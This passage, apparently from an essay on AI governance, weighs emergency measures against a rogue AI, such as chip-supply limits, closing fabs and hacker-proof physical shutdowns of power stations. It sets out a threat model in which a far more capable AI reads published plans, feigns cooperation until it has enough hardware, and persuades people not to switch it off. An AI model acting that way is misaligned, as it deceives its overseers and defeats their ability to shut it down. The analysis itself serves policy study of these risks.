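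Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. This objection is most convincing against monitoring every use of chips. It is weaker against closing chip factories, which requires no surveillance of ordinary users. But closing them would still make existing chips scarcer and more valuable, and governments would be tempted to decide who got them.

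Gruetzemacher favours preparations that are easier to accept politically. Governments could store food and medicines, and make sure people can physically shut down power stations in ways no hacker can override. These measures would also be useful in other disasters. They would make an emergency shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one. They complement limits on compute but can't replace them, because they would not reduce the number of chips available to a rogue AI.

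### Denial against a far more capable mind

Some people think that no response plan could work against an AI much more intelligent than humans. Gruetzemacher associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development. The best argument for it is that such an AI could read the published plans and would have no reason to reveal itself while they could still succeed. It could cooperate until it had enough hardware and people relied on it too much to switch it off. American planners misjudged how many ball bearings Germany had in store, and people would be much more likely to overlook what a more intelligent adversary had prepared.

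Gruetzemacher replies that people don't have to outwit such a system if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits. It cannot compute without electricity, however intelligent it is. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also object to inferring human extinction directly from advanced intelligence. They ask for separate evidence that each safeguard along the way would fail.

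These replies show that superior intelligence does not guarantee victory, but they do not fully answer the argument about timing. A physical switch works only if someone decides to use it, and a very capable AI might be good at persuading people that they didn't need to. Emergency denial is therefore most promising against a system that is not far beyond human ability and has only just escaped. Against a much more capable system, the measures most likely to help are those taken before it exists, such as limiting the supply of chips or not building it.
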